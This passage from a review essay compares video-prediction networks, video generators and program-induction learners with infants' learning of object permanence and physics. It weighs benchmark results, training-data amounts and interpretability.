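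This is good evidence that a network can learn about visible objects from an amount of video comparable to what a child sees. The physics test was fairly easy, since a prediction only had to be closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. More importantly, it did not test object permanence. The network compares only two frames less than half a second apart, and Aw and colleagues say that testing permanence would require a longer memory.

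Aw and colleagues also describe their approach as a form of "architectural nativism". The network learns its content from video, but they supply the procedures for extracting objects, depth and motion. A defender of core knowledge could reasonably ask whether a built-in procedure for finding things that move together is already knowledge about objects. Aw and colleagues reply that such procedures are small and contain no stored facts, and they leave open whether infants might learn them.

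### Networks that draw the future

Video generators show their predictions as images, so their mistakes about hidden objects are visible. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a screen passes in front of three objects. The generator Seedance 2.5 moved an oversized screen through an empty area, and the three objects appeared there when the screen left. In another test, a model trained for permanence showed three hidden balls reappearing in the right order and lanes. Training can therefore teach a model to keep track of hidden objects, but ordinary training to generate realistic video does not guarantee it.

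Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, compared 11 generators with systems that measure a scene explicitly. They used pairs of nearly identical pictures with different outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and one just past that point. The best generator showed the correct outcome for both pictures in 18.3% of pairs. Random guessing would score 25%, while always showing the same outcome would score 0%.

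A language model that wrote code to measure the picture came close to the true tipping point. When Luo and colleagues told the generators the correct outcome, the best one drew it correctly for both pictures in 73.7% of pairs, so its main difficulty was predicting the outcome. These results show an advantage for explicit measurement, but the tasks concern balance, fit and collisions, and the code-writing model had learned from human text.

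### Ten frames and hundreds of hours

The learners differ in how much data they use, how much that data is prepared, whether they start with object structure, and whether people can read what they have learned.

| Learner | Data | Input | Object structure supplied | Can researchers read the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fränken and colleagues' program learner | Ten frames per scene, plus unreported training for the encoder | Visual codes separated into bitmasks | An operation that shifts whole shapes | Yes |
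| PLATO | 50,000 to 300,000 clips | Images with object outlines | Outlines and tracking | No |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours to about 15 years of different video | Raw video | None | No |
| Zero-shot World Model | 132 to 868 hours of children's video | Pairs of raw frames | None in the network, but a procedure for finding objects | Partly, by changing patches and comparing predictions |

The program learner starts with trained visual codes and an operation that moves whole shapes, whereas a video network must learn during its hours of training to represent edges, surfaces and motion before it can predict what an object will do. The first two columns therefore do not show that program learning needs thousands of times less data.

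The program learner infers a rule for one scene from ten frames, while a video network can apply what it has learned to new scenes. A fair comparison would give both learners the same encoder and frames, then test them on new objects. Evans and colleagues came closest to this when they compared their engine with small networks on single short sequences. Their results favour programs when data are scarce and already divided into meaningful parts.

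But Johnson estimates that infants have several hundred hours of visual experience by two months, which is within the range of the head-camera datasets. A theory of how infants first learn that objects persist can therefore assume a learner that needs more than ten frames, but that learner must be able to use experience from before about four months. Most of the head-camera recordings come from older children, who can sit, crawl or walk.

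Programs have a clearer advantage when researchers want to know what a learner has learned. The program (λ (move x n)) predicts where a block will be in any later frame, and researchers can see by reading it that it has no instruction to delete the block behind a screen. Xie and Alanwar had to build a special test of V-JEPA 2's internal predictions to discover that it loses a hidden ball. Being easy to inspect makes programs useful to scientists, but it is no reason to think that infants use them.

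V-JEPA detects many impossible events in short, simple videos without explicit programs. Infants may still use programs, because different mechanisms can produce the same response. They may also start with a built-in representation of objects, even though V-JEPA succeeds without one. The evidence from these networks is even weaker for persistence through a long occlusion, because the released V-JEPA 2 usually fails at it and the networks that succeed were trained specifically for this task.
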